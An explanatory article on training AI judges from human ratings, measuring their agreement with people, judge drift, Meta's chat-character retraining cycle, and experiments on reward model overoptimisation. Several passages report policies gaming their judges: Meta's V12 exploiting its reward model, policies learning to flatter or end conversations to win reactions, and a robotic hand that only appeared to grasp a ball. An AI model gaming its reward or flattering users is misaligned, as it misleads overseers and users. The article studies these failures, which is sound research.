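# Training AI judges on human ratings, and what happens when they fall below standard

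## How human ratings become an AI judge, and how the judge is checked

An AI judge is a model that predicts how a person would rate an AI system's output. People rate a limited number of outputs, the judge learns to reproduce their ratings, and it can then score far more outputs than any human team could read. The two common kinds are reward models and LLM judges. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human preferences so that its scores can be used to train another model. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. An LLM judge is a general large language model that grades outputs by following a written prompt or rubric. LLM judges came later and now do much of the routine grading of AI products. Scores from either kind can diverge from human judgement. Whether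 anyone notices depends on what the original ratings recorded and how carefully someone later compares the judge's scores with people's ratings.

### What a rating records

In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies his textbook on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote from the same prompt. There is no correct goldfish poem, but a reader can prefer one without being able to write either. Reward models are trained on records of such preferences. Each record contains the prompt, both responses and which one the reader chose.

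Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a rater weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity all at once, but the preference label records only the result. A model trained on such labels may learn to predict that people prefer long or polite answers. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

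Ranking several answers at once yields more comparisons from each reading of a prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent of one another. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones) in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together prevented this.

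A graded label, such as 1 to 7 for overall quality, shows whether an answer is good, but people use the scale inconsistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) dropped absolute scores after early experiments in which people struggled to make fine distinctions with a number, and had labellers pick the best of four texts instead. One compromise is a graded comparison. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Anthropic then reduced the answers to a win or loss for training, so the strength of each preference went unused.

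The last common form is pass or fail, ideally with a written reason. A bare pass or fail costs little to collect and matches the decision a company often has to make, which is whether to show the output. A thumbs-up button collects much the same information. Neither records how good or bad the output is. A written reason restores some of that detail, and readers can see which criterion the output failed, but Lambert observes that written critiques are harder to collect and that developers seldom use them on a large scale.

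A small contract for preference data costs around $500,000, according to Lambert, and might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early batches because the instructions are still changing.

### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number. Call that number r(A) for answer A. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the scores of two answers to the chance that a person prefers one of them:

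P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

Training works backwards from recorded choices to scores. Nobody knows the right scores, so the developers look for weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that make the recorded choices probable. They do this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, if the person picked A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person picked B, which the model had given a 27% chance, the loss is about 1.31. Each comparison moves the two scores in proportion to the prediction's error, multiplied by a small step size.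 The error is 0.27 if the person picked A, which pushes the scores apart, and 0.73 if the person picked B, which pushes them together. InstructGPT's developers did this with rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore has no fixed meaning on its own. InstructGPT's developers had to set a reference point by shifting the scale so that answers written by their own labellers averaged zero. A company that blocks every answer below a fixed score has to make a similar adjustment after each retraining, or the same cut-off will come to represent a different standard.

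The other consequence is that everyone's preferences have to fit on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of three scores can reproduce those preferences. A predicted 73% preference for A can result either from everyone mildly preferring A or from 73% of people loving it and the rest disliking it intensely, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The other route: adjusting a prompt

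A developer can set up an LLM judge without a training run by writing a prompt that gives the criteria and the form of the verdict, perhaps with a few examples that people have already graded. The developer then runs the judge on outputs that have reference labels (human verdicts kept for checking), reads the cases where the judge and the people disagree, and edits the prompt. This is called re-tuning, and it changes only the prompt's wording, whereas retraining uses new human data to change the model's weights.

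Re-tuning a judge's prompt takes hundreds of labels, whereas training a reward model takes tens of thousands. But someone who edits a prompt until the judge agrees with 200 labels has partly fitted the prompt to those labels, and can overestimate how good the judge is. A fair test uses labels that played no part in the editing. Some biases also come from the underlying model, and a better description of quality in the prompt may not remove them.

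Developers use judges for training, gating and measurement. Training uses the judge's scores to make the model being trained (the policy) produce more of the answers that score well. As a gate, the judge controls what users see, by picking the best of several answers or holding back a bad one. For measurement, its average verdict goes into a report or onto a dashboard. The same error rate does different damage in each use. Training pushes the policy towards answers that the judge overrates, a problem known as overoptimisation. At a gate, each bad answer the judge misses reaches a user. In measurement, random errors mostly cancel out but a consistent bias does not, and if the purpose is to compare systems, the judge only has to rank them as people would.

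### Measuring agreement with people

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer a person chose, in comparisons it wasn't trained on. Guessing gives 50%. For the reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which assessed summaries of Reddit posts, doubling the training data raised accuracy by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. Collecting more labels of the same kind may therefore do little to improve a weak judge.

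Pass-or-fail verdicts need more care because failures are usually rare. If a person and the judge each fail 10 out of 100 chatbot answers, but only 5 of those failures are the same, they agree on 90 answers even though the judge passes half of the answers the person failed.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 85 | 5 |
| Person fails | 5 | 5 |

Although they agree on 90 answers out of 100, the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches, is only 5 out of 10, so using it as a gate would let half of the bad answers through. Its specificity, the share of good answers it lets through, is 85 out of 90, or 94%.

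Cohen's kappa is a single number meant to expose this. It discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two raters who each passed 90% of answers at random would both pass 81 of the 100 and both fail 1, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. *AdversaBench* (2026) follows the usual convention of counting kappa above 0.8 as strong and 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate, so 0.44 is poor. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

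Kappa can be misleading when nearly all items belong to one class, because the agreement expected by chance is then so high that a few disagreements sharply lower the score. In a validation exercise for *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three expert raters agreed 99.0% of the time on a question where 99.3% of the labels were the same, but their average kappa was 0.17. Some researchers therefore omit kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports raw agreement and two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which do not drop sharply when one label dominates.

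That is reasonable for asking whether human raters share an understanding of the task, but a judge that has to find rare failures seems to me the worst case for these measures. In the example above, the judge that catches half of the failures gets a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.88, while the judge that passes everything gets 0.80 and 0.89, so neither measure shows that the first judge is better. Sensitivity and specificity, reported separately, don't have this problem.

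Agreement percentages also depend on which items they cover. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on three public sets of labelled answers. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert verdicts, the best judge by kappa was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 84.9% agreement but a kappa of only 0.511. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it, because it would have to be 69%, and three equally common labels (A, B or tie) would produce only about 33%. More likely, the percentage leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

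Their warning about repeatability is sounder. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts each time they saw the same items, with test-retest scores above 0.95. Yet the order of the answers strongly affected both judges' verdicts. When every pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge should favour each position half the time, but Qwen was off by 19 points. Re-running a judge will not reveal an error it makes every time.

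### How often people agree with one another

An AI judge can't agree with every rater when the raters disagree with each other, and they often disagree on the comparisons used to train reward models. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data did so 77.3% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons and with their hired labellers on 77%. When they tested their larger reward model on news articles, it matched labellers' preferences 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the labellers matched each other (66.9%).

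Agreement falls further when the choices are harder. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on about 60% of their best-of-four choices, where guessing would give 25%, and with hired labellers on 38% in one task and 46% in another. Agreement can be much higher when the categories are clear. Two annotators for *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), who marked software skills as core, helpful or irrelevant to a request, agreed 97.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.965. No single human agreement rate applies to every task, so the rate used to check a judge has to come from the same task, and preferably from the same items.

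Some disagreement between raters is error, which better tools can reduce. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabeled a trusted set of comparisons. Without AI tools, they matched the original human labels 81% of the time on one group of tasks and 76% on the other. With help from an LLM and similar examples retrieved for reference, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. The remaining disagreement may be irreducible because some preferences are ill-defined, as acknowledged in the paper.

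A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, but only up to a limit. Suppose two random raters agree 73% of the time on two-way choices. If every item splits people in the same proportion, that split must be about 84 to 16, and a perfect judge that always sided with the majority would match a random rater 84% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on some items and evenly divided on the rest, the same judge would match a random rater only 73% of the time. The ceiling lies somewhere between the two. It is therefore unsurprising that in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) an LLM matched three experts on 95.7% of annotations, while the experts matched each other on 92.6%. Similarly, *TaP* (2025) found LLM-human agreement of up to 90%, compared with nearly 80% among human annotators. The higher agreement means that the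 model is less erratic than a person, not that it is a better judge.

The threshold is the level of measured performance below which somebody investigates or repairs the judge. If raters agree with each other 73% of the time, the judge cannot reach a threshold of 90% agreement with single human labels, however often its owners retrain it. The owners can lower the threshold, or they can have several people label each item and check the judge against the majority.

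### Why a threshold needs a margin

All these figures are estimates from a sample. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of 300 labelled items, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 300), or about 4 percentage points, either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 89%. Sensitivity is less certain because it is calculated only from the failing items. With 60 failing items and a sensitivity of 85%, the interval extends about 9 points either way. If one output in ten fails, finding 60 failures means labelling about 600 outputs.

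Suppose the threshold is 85% and this month's check gives 82%. With a sample of 300 items, the true rate could still be 86%, so the result doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Comparing two months is harder because both results are uncertain, and a 5-point fall between two samples of 300 could be due to chance. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many labels.

Acting only when the whole interval lies below the threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. A judge whose true rate is exactly at the threshold would still trigger an alarm in about 2.5% of checks, which gives a 26% chance of at least one alarm in twelve monthly checks. This rule also takes longer to detect real declines, so a judge that has slipped by 3 points may go unnoticed for months. Whether false alarms or missed declines are worse depends on the use, and a gate on dangerous advice probably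 needs a more sensitive rule than a dashboard does.

These calculations assume independent items, and 36 pairs from one prompt are far from independent, so real margins are often wider. The simple formula is also unreliable near 100%. For agreement on 49 of 50 items, a better formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range from about 90% to just under 100%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, gives a 95% interval beside each study's agreement figure, which is a practice worth copying.

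Judge drift is the loss of agreement between a judge and people over time. When the fall is too large to be chance, it can have three causes. The outputs may change. Ziegler and colleagues warned that as training alters a policy, its reward model has to score texts unlike any it learned from, which is an instance of distribution shift. The judge may change, because someone edits its prompt or the supplier replaces the model behind it. Or the human standard may change, because people's preferences shift, as Lambert notes, both during labelling and after it. All three can lower agreement by the same amount, and new labels from the same raters are not enough on their own to identify the cause.

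## Retraining with every batch of ratings: Meta's chat characters

One way to deal with judge drift is to retrain the reward model on a set date or whenever a new batch of labels arrives, whether or not anyone has measured a decline. Meta took this approach with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In 2026 its researchers published figures for how accurately each reward model predicted ratings collected after that model was trained.

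### Earlier timetables

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels while the policy was still training, so that the reward model would keep seeing the policy's current outputs. Training ran for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response. The researchers fixed in advance how many labels they needed before episode n:

labels needed = initial + (total − initial) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

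The square puts most of the labelling early, when the policy is changing fastest. Half of the additional labels were due by 29% of the way through training, and training paused if the labellers fell behind. The reward model trained once before the first episode and 19 more times afterwards, after equal numbers of new labels. Each time, it started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

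The comparison policy's reward model had the same number of labels, all on the original model's outputs. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style, labellers split almost evenly between the two policies. For summaries, they preferred the policy with fresh labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%, without explaining the difference.) These results come from single training runs. In the same set of comparisons, a policy with 30,000 labels beat one with 60,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, so chance differences between runs can evidently produce gaps of this size.

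Continuous labelling also made quality control harder. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that worker's labels. The summarising policy ended up copying whole sentences, probably because labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, and the researchers noticed too late. They recommended working in batches instead: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, then collect labels on the new policy's outputs.

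Anthropic and Meta both did something close to this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their reward models and policies about once a week. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Meta's stated reason was that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without labels on the newest outputs. It cited earlier research for this claim and reported no measured fall of its own.

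There is a good theoretical reason to expect one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot match human preferences everywhere, as is presumably true of all reward models. Training finds the weights that best fit the old policy's outputs. Once the policy has changed, different weights would fit its outputs best, and training on the old outputs won't find them, even with unlimited labels.

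But accuracy can also fall from batch to batch when nothing is wrong with the judge. As Llama 2's policies improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. The helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 80.7% of the pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the near-ties. Bai and colleagues found accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67% on outputs from successively better policies. Their final reward model had trained on data from all three, so stale training data can't explain the decline. Their comparison of two equally large training sets is better evidence for fresh labels, because crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had trained partly on newer outputs.

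*Llama 2* also describes two precautions relevant to Meta's later work. The team held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test set. They also scored the policy with a second reward model, trained on public data, to check whether their own had diverged from human preferences, and saw no sign that it had.

### One cycle

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters, which users create and share. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed between August 2024 and March 2025, 19 to 41 days apart.

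A cycle begins when a new version goes live and Meta logs its conversations. Software filters them for privacy and safety and removes near-duplicates. It also limits any one character to 3% of the sample so that a few popular characters don't dominate the ratings.

Annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and pick the more engaging reply. In the static version of the task, the conversation comes from the logs. In the interactive version, they chat with the character themselves and choose a reply after every turn. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. Meta filters the pairs by differences in length and emoji count, because a reward model could otherwise learn to score replies on those features.

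The labels are used to train two reward models, both built on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. The pointwise model scores each reply separately and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The pairwise model reads both replies together and predicts which one annotators would prefer. Only the pointwise score is used as a reward in reinforcement learning. Meta uses both models to compare candidate versions, hoping that a policy that has learned to exploit one will still score badly on the other. This safeguard is limited because both models are trained on labels from the same annotators and can make the same mistakes.

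Meta also trained smaller models to predict what users do, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or reacting with a thumbs-up. Chai Research, a chatbot company, had earlier relied much more on user behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models built from 50 million partial conversations, labelled with what the user did next. Nie and colleagues considered such signals too noisy for the main role, which they gave to annotators.

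Meta then trains the new policy. Candidate models write several replies to recent prompts, the reward model picks the best reply to each, and Meta keeps it if its score is above a cut-off. Meta trains Llama 3.1 70B on these replies, along with safety data and other material. It then does a short round of training directly on preference pairs to fix urgent problems, followed by reinforcement learning against the pointwise score.

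The last step is a seven-day A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the current one. Meta reports engagement breadth, which is how often users engage at all during the week, and engagement depth, which is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at least once. Depth can be misleading because it would rise if a new version drove away casual users, even if nobody used the characters more.

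One of these tests compared two copies of the same starting model, one trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions. The recent prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is randomised evidence for keeping prompts up to date, but not for retraining the judge, because the test compared sets of prompts, not reward models.

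### Accuracy on batches the judge had not seen

Nie and colleagues tested four pointwise reward models on the batches of labels from September, October, November and December 2024. Each model had trained on all the data up to and including the batch in its name. Each cell gives static accuracy first and interactive accuracy second, in per cent.

| Reward model | Sept. batch | Oct. batch | Nov. batch | Dec. batch | All data to Dec. |
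|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 | 65.2 / 57.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 | 67.2 / 62.7 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 | 72.0 / 63.2 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 | 74.6 / 65.0 |

The models scored between 55% and 62% on static batches later than their training data, and between 50% and 55% on interactive ones, barely better than guessing. The December model scored 74.2% on its own newest static batch and 66.9% on the interactive one, both 12 points above the November model. Taken at face value, the table shows that the judge loses most of its skill within a month and that each retraining restores it.

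That reading depends on the test items having been kept out of training, which the paper never states for these figures. It mentions keeping evaluation conversations separate from training conversations, but in connection with a different measurement. The later results give reason for suspicion. The September model's accuracy on static pairs was 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on batches one, two and three months later. If the policy were gradually moving away from the data the judge was trained on, accuracy should keep falling. Instead, it dropped once and then stayed roughly flat, as it would if the real difference were between pairs the model had trained on and pairs it had not.

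A separate experiment in the same paper also suggests that the 72% to 74% scores on familiar batches may partly measure how well a reward model fits its own training set. The researchers divided a set of user conversations into training and test data, and their pointwise models scored only 59% to 60% against a single annotator's labels. The models scored about 71% when the test was restricted to pairs on which three annotators agreed. The 59% to 60% is much closer to the scores on unseen batches than to those on familiar ones, but the data were different, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

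The December column is a cleaner comparison because the first three models can't have trained on that batch. Their static accuracy was 57.5%, 55.5% and 61.9%, and their interactive accuracy was 51.3%, 52.1% and 54.6%. More data, or more recent data, seems to have helped a little. Nie and colleagues don't give the number of test items, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for these differences.

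New batches hardly improve accuracy on old ones. After three further batches, static accuracy on the September data had risen by less than two points. Meta's researchers conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. If so, the judge is learning the latest comparisons rather than a general sense of what makes a reply engaging, and Meta has to keep paying for labels to keep the judge accurate.

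This also affects how to interpret the most encouraging figures in the table, the rises from 65.2% to 74.6% on all static data and from 57.3% to 65.0% on all interactive data. The test set includes every batch up to December, and each successive model had trained on more of those batches. Most of the rise would appear even if the models had not improved at judging new conversations.

The old labels remain useful. Accuracy on earlier batches didn't fall as new ones arrived, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the annotators' guidelines nearly constant. If the annotators' standard had changed a great deal, new labels would probably have conflicted with old ones and lowered that accuracy. The steady accuracy suggests that the outputs changed more than the standard did, though this conclusion, too, is weaker if the models were tested on their training data.

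Meta's policies made large gains in the same months, even though the judge used to train them was weak on new conversations. This may be partly because the judge's task is easier in training than in its test. It chooses among several replies to one prompt, some of them plainly bad, whereas annotators often see two good ones. A small advantage can also add up over many prompts.

### When the judge's score is too high

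Before launch, Meta asked people to compare each version with the one before it. It also calculated the reward model's win rate, which is how often the model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. People preferred the new version between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's win rates were between 53.6% and 57.6%. The reward model's rate was higher than the human rate every time, by as much as 7 percentage points, and overoptimisation would produce a gap in that direction. The published results include no human win rates after launch, when A/B tests became the main outside check.

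That check caught the twelfth version, V12, in November 2024. Its reward model win rate was 70.7% on user conversations, the highest of any version, but only 43.7% on internal conversations (those by Meta's own testers and contractors). In the A/B test, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%. Nie and colleagues diagnosed overoptimisation: the policy had begun producing replies that the reward model scored unreliably, and had learned to do well on one kind of conversation at the expense of others.

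They responded by setting a maximum win rate instead of the usual minimum. Win rates should stay below 65%, ideally at 60%, and a large gap between the user and internal figures is a separate warning. According to the paper, the versions after V12 kept to these limits and engagement recovered, but the results for all eight public versions don't quite support this.

| Version | Win rate, user (%) | Win rate, internal (%) | Breadth change (%) | Depth change (%) |
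|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.38 | +3.5 |
| V9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.73 | +1.4 |
| V10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.09 | +3.8 |
| V11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.47 | +18.2 |
| V12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| V13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.12 | +19.4 |
| V14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| V15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.41 | +5.0 |

V14 came after the rule and broke it, with a win rate of 68.1% on user conversations, but produced the largest gain in breadth. V11 would have broken it too. A 65% ceiling on the user win rate would have flagged V12, the one failure, but also wrongly flagged two of the three most successful versions. The paper also mentions a 70% ceiling, which would have separated V12 from the rest, but only just. The gap between the two win rates separates V12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 for V14, the next largest. It also makes more sense as a warning, since a real improvement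 should show up in both kinds of conversation. Still, Meta had only one clear failure to learn from, and many different rules would fit it.

The claim that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth is also slightly wrong. V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth, so six improved both. Only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) did so by more than chance could easily explain.

Nie and colleagues don't report withdrawing V12. They describe changes to its successors, including new annotation guidelines and a different mix of data to reduce what they call V12's aggressive use of emojis. That description is doubtful, because their detailed results show emojis in 16.7% of V12's replies, compared with 20.2% of V10's.

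The failure also led Meta to stop considering its models of user behaviour as direct rewards. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or saying good night, so a policy trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter. OpenAI had similar trouble with ChatGPT in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a related live test with at least a million prompts in each group. Training with a reward model that predicted "Love" reactions raised them by 9.7% when the reward had moderate weight and by 28% when it had heavy weight, but the heavily weighted version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. Meta now uses its behaviour models only to help choose among candidate replies for the next training set.

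Some of the faults Meta found were in the judge, and more labels appear to have helped. The reward model favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi, so Meta collected extra preference pairs and also added Hindi examples to the policy's training data. On a set of difficult cases, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Because Meta made both changes, the drop can't be attributed to the retrained judge alone.

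In another experiment, the researchers removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise a reply's score. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because the policy was imitating emojis in the earlier turns of the conversation. The remedy was to clean the prompts, since retraining the reward model would not have helped.

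### Engagement and welfare

The training and testing described so far both treat engagement as the goal. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the A/B tests measured how much people used the characters. A lonely person who spends three hours a night with a character counts as a success on both measures, whether or not it is good for them. Retraining will not correct this, because annotators judge each new batch of replies by the same criterion.

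Some evidence suggests that heavy chatbot use can go with poor well-being. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Sheds Light on AI Companions* describes a study in which people who used Character.AI, a rival service, mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and lower still when their conversations were more intense. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that OpenAI's research linked heavy chatbot use with loneliness and less socialising. Both findings are correlations, which may arise because lonely people are more likely to seek out chatbots. Nie and colleagues themselves cite an article by De Freitas and others titled *AI companions reduce loneliness*.

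The paper has no direct reply to the objection. It describes the characters as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, and lists safeguards: automatic classifiers that block unsafe prompts and replies, human review of doubtful characters, and adversarial testing before each release. It also reports that characters broke their instructions less often and that replies became less preachy. Both results measure the replies rather than how users were doing.

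The safeguards also had limits. Meta's internal guidelines, revealed in the summer of 2025, had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that the company later decided to cut off teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a revised version was ready. Nothing links this to a particular version of the model, but an engagement test would not have detected the problem, and those conversations might have raised the model's score.

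Meta was unusually well placed to find out more because it was already assigning users at random to new and old versions, which removes the main weakness of the correlational studies. Giving both groups a short questionnaire about loneliness or mood would have shown whether a version that increased use also left people better or worse off. Seven days is probably too short for such effects to appear, so some users would have needed to stay in their groups longer.

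## Does retraining stop a model from exploiting its judge? Laboratory experiments

Meta retrained its judge in every cycle, and V12 still overoptimised it. It's hard to tell from a live product whether more retraining would have helped, because the policy, the annotators' guidelines and the users' conversations were all changing, and people can't rate every reply at every stage of training. Researchers have therefore run smaller experiments in which another model rates replies in place of people, so they can measure true quality, as that model defines it, at any stage of training.

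### Why training exposes a judge's errors

A judge's test accuracy measures how well it rates ordinary outputs. Training favours the outputs the judge scores highest, including those it overrates.

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. This judge picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, which is respectable for a reward model. But answers that score 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point better in true quality. On average, half of any gain in the score comes from the judge's error, even though the judge is no less accurate than its test suggested.

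Random error of this kind only slows progress, because true quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the judge's errors have to get worse as the policy changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of a judge trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which may go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen this happen in other experiments, where policies gave very long answers to requests that called for short ones.

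### Quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure this decline at many stages of training, but that would have taken too many human labels. They instead used a reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion parameters, as a "gold" standard. Whichever answer it scored higher counted as the better one. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to score the policies' answers.

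The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the judge picks one, without any change to the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the outputs had moved from the original policy's. For each of the new policy's answers, the probability that the new policy writes it is divided by the probability that the original policy does. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio, so a divergence of 10 means that the typical ratio is about 22,000 to 1.

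Their curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the original policy's average gold score set to zero, the gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the judge, and the researchers fitted them separately for each method.

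Take the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1. At d = 2, true quality is 1.6 points above the original policy's. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, is down to 1.6 again at d = 8, and is back to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than if nobody had used the judge at all. Throughout the decline, the judge's own score typically keeps rising. (The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.)

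The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves a policy much further for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fitted when they tested it with 60,000. A larger judge raised the peak quality. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but it overoptimised by about the same amount. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, a standard precaution, worked like stopping training early and did not improve the best quality available at a given distance from that point.

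A simulated human is useful for finding the shape of the curve and which changes to the procedure move the peak. But the gold model always gives the same verdict on the same pair, whereas human labellers often disagree. Its standard also never shifts, so the experiments leave out one cause of judge drift. The gold model and the smaller judges had the same architecture, so they may share some errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error raises its gold score.

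Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation ignores any gap between the labels and what people actually want, which is its largest omission. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their simulation would count that hand as a success because it treats the labels as the truth.

### What more labels can buy

In these experiments, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more comparisons meant higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times made no difference to the gold score.

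The returns diminish quickly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and, for each judge, found the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. They also derived an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

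gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) better than average, and a policy with information about only those answers can't exceed that. With p = 1, the limit is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, an increase of 38% for a thousand times as many labels.

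The derivation assumes that labels give no information about answers outside the labelled set, which is odd, since reward models are meant to generalise to new answers. The measurements are better evidence because they come from prompts the judges had not trained on. For the smallest judge, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear. They persisted when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, although the fit was then between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract.

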